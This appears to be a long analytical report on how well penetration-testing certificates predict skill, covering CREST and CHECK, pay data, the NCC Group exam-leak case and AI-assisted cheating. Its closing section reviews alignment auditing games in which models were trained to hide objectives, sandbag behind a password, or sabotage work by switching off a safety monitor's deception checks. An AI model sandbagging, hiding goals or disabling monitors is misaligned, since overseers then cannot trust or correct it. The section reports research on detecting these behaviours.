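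Several of the teams' failures had little to do with hacking skill. One team split its notes between shared files and a whiteboard, and lost track of which machines anyone had examined. Another spent a long time trying to gain full control of a Linux server before realising that it was the wrong route. Most certification exams test candidates alone, so a certificate is weak evidence that someone can keep track of a team's work. The exams also poorly test the ability to decide when to abandon an approach.

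The interviews record what students believed about their own performance. Ducoste and colleagues did not relate the teams' answers to the number of flaws each team found, and a team that did badly may not know why. A researcher who followed the participants into their careers could still use the competition's results to see whether members of the teams that scored best on the common target later found more flaws in paid work. But one person's contribution would be difficult to separate, because teams change from year to year and the judges' scores include the presentation.

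### Whether past results predict better than certificates

A buyer who distrusts certificates might instead ask what flaws a tester has found before. In a rough comparison from the university study, all five of the highest-scoring professionals had published flaws, as had two of the lower five. The seven with published flaws averaged 70.7 points, and the three without averaged 39.1. If published flaws were unrelated to scores, there would be a one in twelve chance that all three people without any would fall in the lower half.

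This looks better than the result for the OSCP, but the same group of ten can't show that past results predict performance better than certificates in general. The four people with the most certificates had all published flaws too, so both explanations predict the same top four. The severity of the published flaws was also a poor guide to rank. P9, who had found critical flaws in widely used software and runs a penetration-testing firm, came seventh, and P6, who had found a critical flaw, came ninth.

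Past results should be informative, because someone who has found a new flaw in real software has done the whole job, including deciding where to look, without a syllabus or hints. A record of published work may also cover years, while an examination lasts hours. But the record shows only successes. It doesn't show how long the person spent on them or what they overlooked, so a tester who found one flaw after examining a hundred programs has the same entry as one who found a flaw after examining two.

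Bug-bounty programmes, in which companies pay outsiders for each valid flaw they report, have the same limitation on a larger scale, because bounty totals mix skill with hours worked and choice of target. Someone who hunts full-time on one company's websites will collect many more rewards than a careful tester with one free evening a week, even if the part-time tester finds a larger share of the flaws in whatever they examine. To compare hunters fairly, a researcher would need to know how long each had spent on the same system, which the companies usually can't see. Hunters can also leave a hard target for an easier one, whereas a hired tester has to work on the system in the contract.

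Reviews and years of experience, which buyers may also treat as past results, deserve less trust because they can accumulate without anyone measuring coverage. All seven freelancers who tested the login page had overwhelmingly positive reviews, but five of them found nothing important. One had over 100 positive reviews and claimed more than 20 years' experience.

Results on a common target avoid most of these problems because every tester has the same system and roughly the same time. If enough testers took part, these results would make a better record than bounties or reviews. The practical obstacle is that most professional testing is confidential. P10 reported finding many flaws for clients that would have deserved public entries, but could give no details because of non-disclosure agreements. P10's public record therefore looks the same as that of someone who has never found anything,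 and a new client can check little besides a single certificate.

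## What testers, buyers and employers say

Academic researchers and the UK government have asked clients, testers and employers how well certificates and approvals work. The answers are good evidence on matters such as cost and buyers' confusion, but not on flaws that both client and tester missed.

### The 54 interviews

The fullest answers come from interviews that Knowles and colleagues finished by 2015. They spoke to 32 people at 22 testing firms, 15 people at 12 client organisations, and 9 people from 7 coordinating bodies, including CREST, CESG and Tigerscheme, another British examining body. The total was 54 people, because two spoke for both a testing firm and a coordinating body. The clients ranged from businesses with fewer than ten staff to a large financial institution, and five worked in local government.

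Thirteen of the 22 testing firms were CREST members and eight had CHECK approval, which gave many interviewees a stake in the schemes. The British Standards Institution (BSI), the national standards body, was a partner in the research and employed one of the three authors.

Interviewees thought well of the existing certificates. They opposed a new standard for individual testers partly because they believed CREST and the other examining bodies had already done an exemplary job and put the UK ahead of the rest of the world. A few complained that the schemes for firms weren't independent enough of the industry, but most thought the schemes had made firms more professional. Firms often gave CHECK or CREST approval as a reason for adopting ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO 9001, international standards for information security and quality management.

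That last answer is the most useful of the favourable ones, since a firm knows why it changed its own procedures. Praise for individual testers' skill is weaker evidence, because interviewees would rarely have seen two testers attack the same system.

### Trouble before and after the test

Knowles and colleagues conclude that the market fails at the start of a job, when client and firm agree what to test, and at the end, when the firm reports its findings. This conclusion partly reflects the study's design. They knew testers were hostile to standardising the technical work, so they concentrated on the other phases.

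In interviews, firms often said they tried to find as many vulnerabilities as they could in the time available. The paper concludes, correctly, that the lack of a shared method doesn't necessarily mean poor coverage, but this doesn't show that coverage is good. Some firms said jobs were now too short to test attack code properly before using it.

Firms said that clients chose on price at the start of a job and gave them little chance to ask questions. A firm that does careful manual work may therefore have to compete with one that sells a scan under the same name. Several clients who needed a CHECK test to join the Public Services Network, which connects public bodies, said that their peers deliberately kept the scope narrow because bad results led to penalties. Two CHECK firms had heard the same. This is hearsay, since nobody admitted to doing it. If it does happen, even an excellent tester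 will produce a reassuring report, so better certificates won't help.

Firms were satisfied with the reports they wrote at the end of a job and mostly scathing about everyone else's, which they called "shocking" and "appalling", so they can't all be right. Clients' opinions ranged from "very impressed" to a complaint that reports were often just the output of the Nessus scanner in a PDF. The smallest clients were the happiest, while larger ones generally saw more variation in quality. Larger organisations tend to have IT staff who can judge a report, so a small client's satisfaction is probably weak evidence that its test was good.

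Only seven of the 32 people from testing firms said their reports analysed the root causes of flaws. Nine said they included proofs of concept, such as a command the client can run to see whether a fix worked. One called leaving them out a "business decision", and clients who can't check a fix themselves often have to pay for a retest.

Knowles, Baron and McGarr's earlier market survey for BSI, *Analysis and recommendations for standardization in penetration testing and vulnerability assessment* (2015), attributes the failures in reporting to firms' operational decisions, not individual incompetence. But it also describes the quality of a report's content as a matter of individual capability, which is hard to reconcile with that conclusion. The survey uses the same interviews, so it doesn't independently confirm the later paper. If operational decisions are the main cause, examining testers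 more strictly won't improve reports, but checking firms' reports might. At the time, CESG reviewed CHECK reports. CREST didn't audit its members' reports, and two interviewees from testing firms thought it should.

### Three recommendations and what became of them

The survey and the paper make the same three recommendations:

- Standard terms for the different kinds of test, so that clients know what they are buying and can compare offers.
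- Guidelines on what reports should contain, including root causes, consistent severity scores and an account of how the attack unfolded. These would be voluntary, because firms see their reports as a way to stand out.
- Guidance for auditors on using penetration tests as evidence when they assess an organisation against ISO/IEC 27001.

None of these concerns how testers look for flaws. When Lancaster University announced the survey in 2015, BSI said it would show whether the market wanted new standards. At a BSI workshop that July, participants said a national standard would need the explicit backing of CESG and CREST. The 2016 paper reports no agreement from either, only that people were also exploring an international standard.

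CHECK's current rules on rating flaws partly meet the second recommendation, but buyers' confusion has persisted. For the UK government's *Cyber security skills in the UK labour market 2025* (2025), the research companies Ipsos and Perspective Economics surveyed organisations in 2024 and interviewed 45 people in depth. Interviewees described the market for outsourced security as confusing and fragmented. Among organisations that outsourced some of their security, 40% of charities, 23% of businesses and 13% of public bodies were not confident they could judge whether a provider was good value.

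The figures cover every kind of outsourced security work, so they don't show that CHECK explains the public bodies' greater confidence. Public bodies are also much less likely than businesses to lack basic security skills themselves (14% against 49%), which may be why they find it easier to judge a supplier.

### What employers told the government

The UK government's *Embedding standards and pathways across the cyber profession by 2025* (2022) reports the results of a consultation on whether to regulate the cyber profession by law. One option was to stop people from using certain job titles unless they met the UK Cyber Security Council's standards. The consultation drew 680 responses, 584 from individuals and 96 from organisations, though fewer respondents answered the later questions. The government asked respondents to answer the questions about hiring and pay as employers.

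| Proposal | Individuals against | Organisations against | Organisations in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Require people to meet the Council's standards before using a job title | 64% | 44% | 44% |
| Give priority in hiring to people with a recognised title | 61% | 40% | 34% |
| Pay more for a regulated title | 60% | 38% | 34% |
| Agree that a recognised title would benefit employees | 46% | 26% | 49% |

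Respondents chose to take part, so the percentages don't represent the whole profession. Individuals might oppose a requirement because they would have to meet it, and some of the organisations were qualification providers that might gain from one. The Council hadn't started awarding its titles, so employers were predicting how they would treat a qualification nobody held.

Some respondents said they would rather assess candidates themselves, and others doubted that a title would demonstrate practical skill. Supporters thought titles would make roles more consistent and reassure employers. The government decided not to regulate, but said it might reconsider if too few people took up the Council's standards. Uptake, like CREST's membership figures, would indicate demand but not whether the titles work.

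By 2024, 69% of cyber security businesses had heard of the Council. The 2025 skills study describes views of the professional standards as mixed, though the minister's foreword calls them "well-received". A recruitment agent liked being able to assume that a chartered person had a certain level of expertise. A large security company saw the standards as one more thing to sign up to on top of CREST.

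In January 2026 the UK Cyber Security Council asked Parliament to put its titles into the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The proposed amendments would, for example, require companies that manage other organisations' IT systems to take the titles into account when choosing who handles security risks. The covering letter carries the name and address of The Cyber Scheme, which sells examinations that count towards the titles. The Council argues that titles would give regulators a benchmark they could audit, but it offers no evidence that title holders do better work.

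### Costs and barriers to entry

In 2022, 67% of respondents thought regulating job titles would significantly worsen the skills shortage. Organisations and individuals largely agreed. Many also warned that experienced people without certificates could lose out, and that training costs would burden small firms.

For people already in work, examination fees are probably a smaller burden than gaining the necessary experience. The Cyber Scheme charges £1,600 for its team leader examination, about 3% of the £55,000 median salary that employers advertised for core cyber security jobs in 2024. Knowles and colleagues report that CREST estimated the experience needed at 2,500 hours for its entry-level qualification, 6,000 for the CRT and 10,000 for the CCT.

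People need a job to build up most of those hours, and first jobs have become scarcer. The share of core job advertisements for people with less than a year's experience fell from 25% in 2022 to 17% in 2024. But a practical examination that anyone may sit can be a cheaper way into the field than a degree. Among cyber security businesses that had recently recruited, 63% said they had hired through non-degree routes.

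Overlapping certificates add to the cost. After the interviews, CREST and OffSec agreed that OSCP holders could get the CRT by paying a fee and passing another written exam within six months. But a CRT earned this way didn't count towards CHECK, so a tester who wanted to do government work still had to take another exam.

Examiners' time can also limit how many candidates are tested. CESG used to test candidates itself on what it called an "assault course", but handed the job to outside bodies when it couldn't meet demand. An exam in which experts watch candidates work may be more informative than a computer-marked one, but it is harder to offer to everyone who needs it.

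The shortage is harder to judge than in 2022. The estimated annual shortfall of cyber security workers fell from 11,100 in the 2023 edition of the UK government's skills study to 3,800 in the 2025 edition, and advertisements for core jobs fell by a third in 2024. But *Cyber security skills in the UK labour market 2024* (2024) estimated that 27% of businesses lacked advanced skills such as penetration testing, and a year later the figure was 30%. Strict entry rules could therefore still do some harm in penetration testing, even if the wider labour market has eased.

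### Why higher pay doesn't validate a certificate

Lin and colleagues argue for certificates on the grounds that holders earn more and employers prefer them. This argument has some force, because employers spend their own money and watch their staff for years. If certificates were uninformative, a firm could ignore them, hire equally good testers for less and undercut its rivals.

But that reasoning assumes firms are free to ignore certificates and would notice if a tester was bad. A CHECK firm can't ignore them, because it needs staff with the right titles. Employers also can't easily see what their testers miss. When they use a certificate to decide whom to hire for well-paid jobs, its holders will earn more whether or not they are better testers.

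Suppose that 100 testers hold a certificate, 100 don't, and the two groups are equally skilled. Firms that do government work pay £60,000 and hire only certificate holders. Other firms pay £50,000 and hire anyone. If 60 of the holders work for the government firms, average pay among holders is

0.6 × £60,000 + 0.4 × £50,000 = £56,000,

compared with £50,000 for everyone else. A salary survey would find that holders earn 12% more and that the best-paying employers insist on the certificate. Both findings would be accurate, and neither would show any difference in skill. Using them to justify the hiring rule would be circular, because the rule produced them.

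Employers can also value a certificate that has no practical hacking test. Knowles and colleagues found that job advertisements often mentioned EC-Council's Certified Ethical Hacker, which then had only multiple-choice questions. But the advertisements may just repeat what clients ask for or copy other advertisements.

Better pay data could partly reduce this circularity. In the example, holders and non-holders earn the same at firms that hire both, so comparing pay only where nobody requires the certificate would remove the false premium. A premium that remained there and grew as employers got to know their staff would be better evidence that holders were more useful, though it could still reflect qualities other than coverage.

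The change to CHECK's rules offers another test. Team leaders had to hold the Principal title by 31 March 2025, but the deadline itself did not make experienced leaders better at finding flaws. If leaders with the title then began to earn more than equally experienced testers without it, most of the increase would be due to the rule. Examining bodies could also compare the later pay of candidates who narrowly passed with that of candidates who narrowly failed. The two groups should be almost equally skilled, so any large gap would mostly reflect the certificate's value to employers.

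These comparisons would help to explain pay, but none would measure how many flaws testers miss. To measure that, an employer could hire some testers without looking at their certificates, then have everyone test the same system with known flaws. The people marking the reports shouldn't know who is certified. If the certified testers found a larger share of the flaws, the certificate would have predicted a difference in performance that neither the employer's preference nor the salary had caused.

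## When certification failed or was gamed

The evidence so far rests on the assumption that certificate holders solved the examination tasks unaided. In August 2020 someone posted files on GitHub and Dropbox that cast doubt on that assumption for some of CREST's examinations. The files carried the branding of NCC Group, a CREST member. The case has an unusually full public record, but it is a single case, and the misconduct was six to eight years old when the files appeared.

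### From the leak to the verdict

According to Computing's *NCC Group's internal training data*, which drew on reporting by The Register, the files included a folder named "cheatsheets" and a set of CREST's multiple-choice questions with answers. One text file offered a "clone of the app exam so u can pass 1st time" and told readers to ask their line manager to book it.

The file appears to show that NCC Group's candidates could rehearse on a copy of a CREST examination and that some managers were handling the bookings. It doesn't show that any manager knew how the copy was made. A firm may legitimately build a practice network from a published syllabus, and that network could look much like one built from a candidate's memory of the exam.

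CREST first said the files were mainly a member's internal training material, with a small amount of old examination material that CREST no longer used. NCC Group described them as a mixture of its own old training material and unconnected or wrongly attributed content. CREST still updated the two programmes concerned, the infrastructure and web-application versions of the CCT, as a precaution.

*CREST Concludes Investigation and Responds to NCC Group Exam Leak Scandal* (Muncaster, 2021) gives the fullest account of what followed. Mark Turner, who chaired CREST's British arm and was a director at NCC Group, withdrew from the matter. CREST appointed an investigator with no previous connection to CREST, NCC Group or the security industry. He examined about 400 files and found 25 with concerning content, interviewed 22 people in confidence, and ordered a review of NCC Group's training material.

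On 26 August 2021, a year after the leak, CREST announced that NCC Group employees and candidates had broken its code of conduct and the non-disclosure agreements that candidates sign, on two occasions between 2012 and 2014. An employee had improperly discussed the examinations, and someone had written notes based on them. CREST held NCC Group "vicariously responsible", meaning that an employer answers for what its staff do at work even if it did nothing wrong itself.

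A panel from CREST's member-elected executive considered the investigator's report and made recommendations. CREST decided that the breaches did not meet its threshold for expulsion, and instead imposed new security and process requirements on NCC Group. Muncaster notes that some people were unhappy that those responsible went largely unpunished. There may have been few certificates left to revoke, because under today's three-year limit a certificate earned in 2014 would have lapsed by 2017 unless its holder passed the exam again.

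In its reply, NCC Group (2021) accepted the requirements and said it had already improved its processes after an internal investigation. It emphasised findings that the activity had stopped after 2014, and that there was no evidence that the company had known about or condoned it or that any of its candidates had gained an unfair advantage.

Press accounts differ on who posted the files. Muncaster attributes the posting to NCC Group employees, but PortSwigger's *CREST investigation holds NCC Group responsible amid cheating scandal* (2021) reports that nobody established who did it. The second account fits CREST's findings better, since they concern talking about the examinations and writing notes, not posting anything online.

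The accounts also differ on NCSC's role. Muncaster writes that NCSC carried out its own inquiry, while PortSwigger writes that it assisted CREST's. Neither reports a conclusion from NCSC. NCSC evidently kept trusting NCC Group with other work, since NCC Group (2023) announced that August that it was one of the first six providers in a new level of NCSC's incident-response scheme. But this is weak evidence of what NCSC thought about the breaches, because incident response is a different service from penetration testing.

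### Whether anyone gained an advantage

PortSwigger reports that CREST found no "anomalies" suggesting that NCC Group's candidates had benefited, but doesn't explain how CREST looked for them. If CREST compared pass rates, the check could have detected widespread cheating but probably not a few cases.

Suppose that 30 of a firm's staff sat an examination with a 40% pass rate. About 12 would pass, with a standard deviation of 2.7. If five of them had notes that doubled their chance of passing to 80%, the expected number would rise to 14, which is too small a difference to distinguish from luck. These numbers are invented, but a firm with only a few dozen candidates would face the same problem.

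The harm to buyers depends on the share of holders who cheated. In the earlier example of an examination with a validity of 0.33, 63% of those who passed were strong testers, and so were about 41% of those who failed. If one certificate holder in five would have failed without help, the share of strong testers among holders becomes

0.8 × 63% + 0.2 × 41% ≈ 59%.

A certificate that used to raise the chance of hiring a strong tester from 50% to 63% now raises it only to 59%, so it has lost about a third of its value. The better examination, with a validity of 0.6, has also lost about a third, because it now raises the chance to 67% instead of 75%.

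### A member-run body and an unpublished report

Ian Glover, CREST's president at the time, called the response "entirely proportionate", but others in the industry disagreed. The Pwnie Awards, satirical prizes for security researchers and companies, nominated the affair for "Most Epic Fail" two years running. *The 2020 Pwnie Nominee For Most Epic Fail* (Pwnie Awards, 2020) noted that NCC Group had one of the largest teams in the world and employed CREST's chairman.

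A satirical citation is weak evidence of anyone's motives, but CREST's own rules support the structural complaint. Under its *Conflict of Interest Policy* (2026), representatives of member companies elect the Council, and CREST engages its assessors from those companies. The people who judged NCC Group in 2021 therefore came from firms that compete with it and send candidates to the same examinations. This could bias them in either direction, because rivals would gain business if a large competitor lost its membership but would benefit from a lenient precedent if they had similar files.

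Glover answered that the investigator was independent and that all members paid the same membership fee whatever their size, a rule CREST had adopted at the start to avoid conflicts of interest. But a firm with hundreds of testers still brings CREST more examination fees than a firm with ten. CREST has since introduced three membership tiers, which would weaken his argument if they differ in price.

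The other complaint was secrecy. CREST issued a statement and a report of its conclusions, but not everything the investigator had gathered. The Pwnie Awards' *The 2021 Pwnie Nominee For Most Epic Fail* (2021) mocked the explanation that the full report was confidential because of how the investigator had collected the data. The explanation is plausible, because testers who admitted knowing about cheating would have put their jobs at risk and might not have talked without a promise of confidentiality. But outsiders can't check whether the conclusions follow from the interviews, or how the investigator interpreted the file about the cloned exam. The citation also suggests, without evidence, that the scandal was connected to Glover's departure that year after 13 years running CREST.

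Brian Honan, the founder of a security consultancy, told Muncaster that the industry did not hold individuals, firms or certification bodies accountable, and that it needed the power other professions have to censure people or stop them from working. The SANS Institute, which itself sells training and certificates, suggested that outside boards accredit certification bodies and audit them often. Auditors from outside the industry would have at least partly answered the complaint that rivals were judging a rival.

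CREST's own reforms concerned training. Glover promised clearer guidance on how members may prepare their staff, and said that firms would have to make declarations about their training material as part of accreditation. In February 2024 CREST clarified that it may punish people who prepare with illegitimately sourced material as well as those who leak it. The sanctions in CREST's *Code of Conduct* (2026) include revoking all of a person's CREST certificates, barring them from its examinations indefinitely and suing them for theft of intellectual property.

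### How a pool of secret tasks decays

Rules like these slow down leaks but can't stop people from remembering what they saw. Suppose that an examining body has 30 vulnerable machines, that each candidate attacks six of them, and that one candidate in 50 later shares a write-up of all six. Each sitting then has a 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.4% chance of exposing any particular machine. After n candidates, the chance that someone has exposed it is

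1 − 0.996ⁿ.

The share of tasks that has leaked comes to 63% after 250 candidates and 87% after 500. Doubling the pool to 60 machines would roughly double the cost and only delay the 63% mark until 500 candidates. A certification body does better to keep replacing old machines than to enlarge its pool.

A Canadian dental examination provides some evidence that reusing questions affects results. The National Dental Examining Board (NDEB) investigated misconduct in its tests, and its *Executive Summary* (2022) reports that 38% of candidates passed its test of fundamental knowledge in August 2021. The board says that the difficulty, blueprint and cohort were the same as in December 2020, but that the August paper had no repeated questions. This implies that repeated questions had been raising the results. Part of that effect may have been innocent, because candidates who resat the test after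 failing would recognise questions.

Remembered answers should help less on a practical examination, where the candidate still has to carry out the attack. But finding the flaw is often the hard part, as it was for ARTEMIS, the AI agent that needed hints to find some of the flaws on the university network. A leaked note identifying the machine with the weak password helps a candidate in the same way.

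The Canadian board responded by reviewing its intellectual property policies, taking legal advice on deterring cheating, and hiring a company to help find its questions on the web. Searching the web catches only public leaks. CREST learned about the NCC Group files when someone posted them, and could then change its examinations. Notes that stay in a firm's shared folder do more damage because the examiners have no reason to replace the questions. Such notes can circulate for years before the examiners hear of them. In the NCC Group case, breaches from 2012 to 2014 came to light in 2020.

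### AI systems as candidates and helpers

AI systems make leaks worse and also let candidates cheat without one. Agents built on models from 2025 could already solve almost half of the Cybench puzzles, which resemble many examination tasks. Automated marking that checks a submitted value can't show whether the candidate or a model found it.

OffSec bans AI chatbots outright. CREST blocks online ones by denying candidates internet access, though a model could have written the notes that CRT candidates upload. CREST's code for certificate holders, which it revised in June 2026, doesn't mention AI tools, so any restriction has to come from each exam's rules.

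The ban on illegitimately sourced material may also be hard to apply to AI. The files from 2020 were on public websites, so they could have been collected as training data for a language model. A candidate who asks such a model for practice questions might receive real ones without knowing it. It is unknown whether this has happened, but CREST could test for it by asking several models for questions and comparing them with its own.

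An examiner who talks to the candidate is more likely to notice work that isn't the candidate's own. The Cyber Scheme's interviews require candidates to explain their choices, and someone who has pasted in a model's commands will often struggle to do so. A written report offers less protection, because a model that can break into a machine can probably describe how it did so. Banning AI from the examination has a drawback if testers use AI agents on clients' networks, because the examination then measures how well people work without their usual tools and may favour different people.

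### Why so few cases become public

If a client complains about a CREST member, the public will probably never hear about it. Under CREST's *Complaints Handling Process* (2025), CREST passes nothing it learns during an investigation to third parties, and normally not even to its own Council. Council members may receive details if CREST recommends removing a firm or revoking a certificate, or becomes directly involved in legal action, but they must sign an extra non-disclosure agreement. CREST may tell "appropriate third parties" about a removal, but may ask them to sign one too. CREST's *Complaints Handling Process (Individuals)* (2025) has almost the same terms for complaints about testers. A buyer could therefore hire a firm with no way of finding out that CREST had recently upheld a complaint against it.

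The accused firm must agree to the investigation process and to any outside experts, and CREST then agrees the experts' recommendations with the firm. CREST doesn't specify what happens if the firm refuses, but a refusal might break the promise members make to supply the information CREST needs for an investigation.

In its *Complaints Process* (2021), published eleven weeks after the verdict in the NCC Group case, CREST promised that nobody previously involved in the subject of a complaint would make, review or approve the decision on it. The 2025 version for companies omits this safeguard, but still bars the managers involved in an original decision from hearing an appeal against it.

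Poor testing is even less likely than cheating to produce a public case. CREST judges a complaint against its codes of conduct and the methods the firm described in its application. It does not guarantee the results of its members' work, so missing a serious flaw is not in itself a breach. The client would have to show that the testers departed from their stated method, perhaps after the firm had erased its test data, and would have to admit its own security failure. This may be why the known examples of bad work by certified testers are vague. For instance, Cradduck's account of CHECK reports full of raw tool output names no firm and gives no figures.

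Other testers are often best placed to notice cheating or careless work, but CREST limits what they may say. Certificate holders may not publish anything "derogatory or disparaging" to CREST, another individual or the dignity of the industry, and CREST alone decides what counts. A candidate who complains about an examination must not reveal its content in the complaint, which would make it harder to prove that a question was already circulating.

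CREST has an official route for whistleblowers and promises not to penalise people who use it to report wrongdoing. It considers anonymous reports but treats them as less credible. Reports can go to an independent third party, or to an investigator if CREST has already appointed one. CREST also warns that whistleblowers who go to the media will in most cases lose their legal protection. The safest way to report cheating is therefore through a confidential process.

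Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because a false complaint could ruin a small firm and an investigator's file might contain live examination questions or a map of a client's network. But other professions publish more without exposing such things. The Canadian dental board released a summary of its inquiry that included a pass rate. The Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA) names people it expels. Its *Disciplinary Committee ordered member excluded with immediate effect* (2026) identifies the member and the first charge against him, failing to disclose three of his firm's audit clients during a 2021 monitoring review, but calls the firm only "Firm A".

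Clients can learn from ACCA's press release that the profession expelled someone and why, although one release doesn't show that ACCA catches most bad auditors, and the case took about four and a half years from the review to the exclusion. Buyers of penetration tests can't tell whether expulsions are rare because few testers deserve them or because certification bodies seldom act. TRUSTe's record with website seals showed that the second is a real possibility. CREST could help buyers judge by publishing how many complaints it received and upheld each year and how many certificates it revoked, without naming anyone or revealing examination questions.

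## How well people and AI agents find hidden behaviour in AI models

A client who buys a penetration test rarely learns what the tester missed. Researchers can see what alignment auditors miss by training a hidden behaviour into a model and giving it to auditors who don't know what to look for. Since March 2025, several groups have run these auditing games with human teams, AI agents or both. Few human auditors have taken part, so the games are better evidence about auditing tools and target models than about how much people differ in skill.

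### Games with human auditors

Samuel Marks and colleagues set the pattern for these audits in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025). They trained a model to please reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training, and to keep this objective secret. According to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), three of the four human teams found the objective. Assuming every team had the same chance of success, the 95% confidence interval for that chance is about 19% to 99%. Four teams are also too few to separate the effect of the auditors' skill from that of their tools and data, and no team could repeat the audit once it knew the answer.

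In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) describe a harder game they ran at the UK government's AI Security Institute with outside partners. A model sandbags when it hides what it can do, for example by failing a test of dangerous knowledge that it could have passed. A red team of three or four people prepared five models. Two did badly on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were harmless, but the red team could give them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the auditors.

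The auditors, also three or four people, spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, varying prompts and examining the models' internal activity. They classified one of the five models correctly. They caught one sandbagger, missed the other and wrongly flagged all three harmless models. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, they classified two correctly. Training on a single correct answer restored a sandbagger's full performance, which exposed the one they had missed. But the same training sometimes improved the harmless models too, so an improvement didn't prove sandbagging.

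An auditor at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, did much better on an easier problem. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and added two benign ones. In one test, a saboteur had to repair a crashing safety monitor, and it stopped the crash by switching off the monitor's checks for deception. Petri, an AI agent that invents scenarios and records how a model responds, produced about 2,100 conversations. Sam Bowman, who does a similar job in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to judge the models. He judged all five correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model.

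These scores don't show that Bowman is a better auditor than the British team. Nobody had trained his saboteurs to hide, whereas the red team built its sandbaggers to fool its auditors. The samples are also tiny. Someone who tossed a coin for each model would get all five right one time in 32, and one or none right six times in 32. Taylor and colleagues say that ten models (including five from a trial game) and one team of auditors are too few to estimate a detection rate.

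### Games with AI agents

AI agents can repeat the same auditing exercise many times because each run starts with no memory of the answer. In Anthropic's *building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), an investigator agent audited the model that Marks and colleagues had given to human teams, and found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts. Its main weakness was sticking to an early hypothesis. Anthropic then ran many agents in parallel and had another agent combine their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%.

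That is less than it may seem. If the attempts were independent and the combining agent always recognised a correct answer, the success rate with four attempts would be

1 − 0.87⁴ ≈ 43%,

and with ten it would be about 75%. Reaching only 42% with many agents suggests that they tended to make the same mistakes, or that a right answer was hard to pick out among wrong ones. Anthropic also developed the agent on the same game it used for the test, so both figures may be too high.

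Another of Anthropic's agents, which searches for any worrying behaviour, found seven of ten planted behaviours. This is a direct measure of the agent's coverage, which no penetration tester's client can get. But the agent also produced many conversations that were only possibly worrying, and a person had to read them.

The largest comparison of tools is AuditBench. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country, in copies of Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B. They trained each behaviour into the model in two ways, using either example conversations or documents describing the behaviour, and used two methods to teach the models not to confess. This gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models. An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end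 of each attempt and succeeded if any was right.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Raw text completion, with a helper model writing varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Sampling the user's next message, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Writing the first words of the model's answer, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Any of the same three techniques, without a helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
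| Summaries of Petri conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The scoring was lenient, because agents could make nine wrong guesses without penalty. Real auditors who reported ten suspicions about every model would soon lose their clients' trust. Every model in AuditBench also has a hidden behaviour, as every machine in the OSCP exam has a way in. AuditBench therefore measures whether an agent can find a hidden behaviour but not whether it can recognise a clean model, the task on which the British team did worst.

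### Skill, access and the target

AuditBench used the same agent throughout, so differences in its results must come from the tools, the targets and luck. The choice of tools changed the success rate by up to 36 percentage points. The target mattered almost as much. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of attempts on the easiest group of models, which were trained on documents, and in 22.2% on the hardest group, which were trained on conversations and had the stronger training against confessing.

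Tools that read or change a model's internal activity did worse on average than the best techniques that only use its text. On the hardest group, the agent did worse with nine of the twelve tools than with ordinary chat alone. With honesty steering, the target often confessed to faults it didn't have, and the agent spent its time on false leads. With Petri's summaries, the agent found excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 attempts instead of 17, but it found another behaviour in 37 attempts instead of 60. A human tester who relies on a scanner may go wrong in the same way.

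Some of the apparent effect of access comes from skill in using it. The agent never tried raw text completion in two-thirds of the attempts where it could use it without a helper. It also often failed to get from evidence to a hypothesis. For example, one model grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, and Petri's summaries described this directly, but the agent mistook it for flattery. ARTEMIS had similar trouble knowing where to look on the university network.

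The auditor's effect is clearest in Anthropic's sabotage game, where the agent and the person worked from the same conversations. Petri's report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Treutlein and colleagues explain that Petri had almost always flagged the incriminating conversations correctly, but lost the evidence when it summarised thousands of conversations. Bowman found the other two saboteurs by going through the conversations with the highest scores, including those for merely bizarre behaviour. The comparison covers only one person and one agent. Treutlein and colleagues also estimate that the agent would have succeeded alone if the benign models had been as well behaved as publicly released Claude models.

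Better tools can also replace access to a model's training data. In Anthropic's 2025 experiments, the agent depended on searching that data and on tools for reading the model's internal activity. A later article on Transformer Circuits Thread, a website for research on how models work inside, describes a tool that puts a model's internal activity into words. Agents with this tool could find the cause of the same model's misbehaviour without seeing its training data. A certificate that someone can find a hidden objective would therefore mean little unless it stated what access and tools they had.

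None of these experiments gave a large number of human auditors the same access. The university study did this for penetration testers, but with only ten of them. Researchers have barely measured how much human alignment auditors differ in skill.

### Planted behaviour and the real thing

A planted objective may be easier or harder to find than one that arises naturally. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, offer the best evidence that it is often easier. They used seven training methods to give small models harmless quirks, such as false beliefs about baking cakes or a habit of mentioning submarines whenever the subject was military. They adjusted the methods until the models showed each quirk about equally often, but tools that read the models' internal activity still found the quirk far more easily after some methods than after others.

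Two results from Szablewski and colleagues suggest that common experiments overstate how well these tools work. The quirk was often harder to find when they mixed examples of it into the model's original training data, which is closer to how a real fault might arise. It was generally much harder still to find when they trained a fresh model on the outputs of one that already had the quirk. The usual method, brief extra training on one narrow subject, seems to leave traces that a naturally arising fault might not.

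But planting a behaviour clumsily can also hide evidence of it. *Pando* (2026) trained models to follow secret decision rules, such as when to buy a car, and tested whether agents could work out the rules. It argues that methods that struggle on these simple targets are unlikely to succeed in real audits. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined a sample of the same models and found that the training had damaged their general abilities. One model, asked to explain its decision, answered without giving any reasons. After they retrained the models by a gentler method, one of the tools tended to become better at revealing the rule in the models whose general abilities recovered most. A tool that fails on a damaged model might therefore do better in a real audit.

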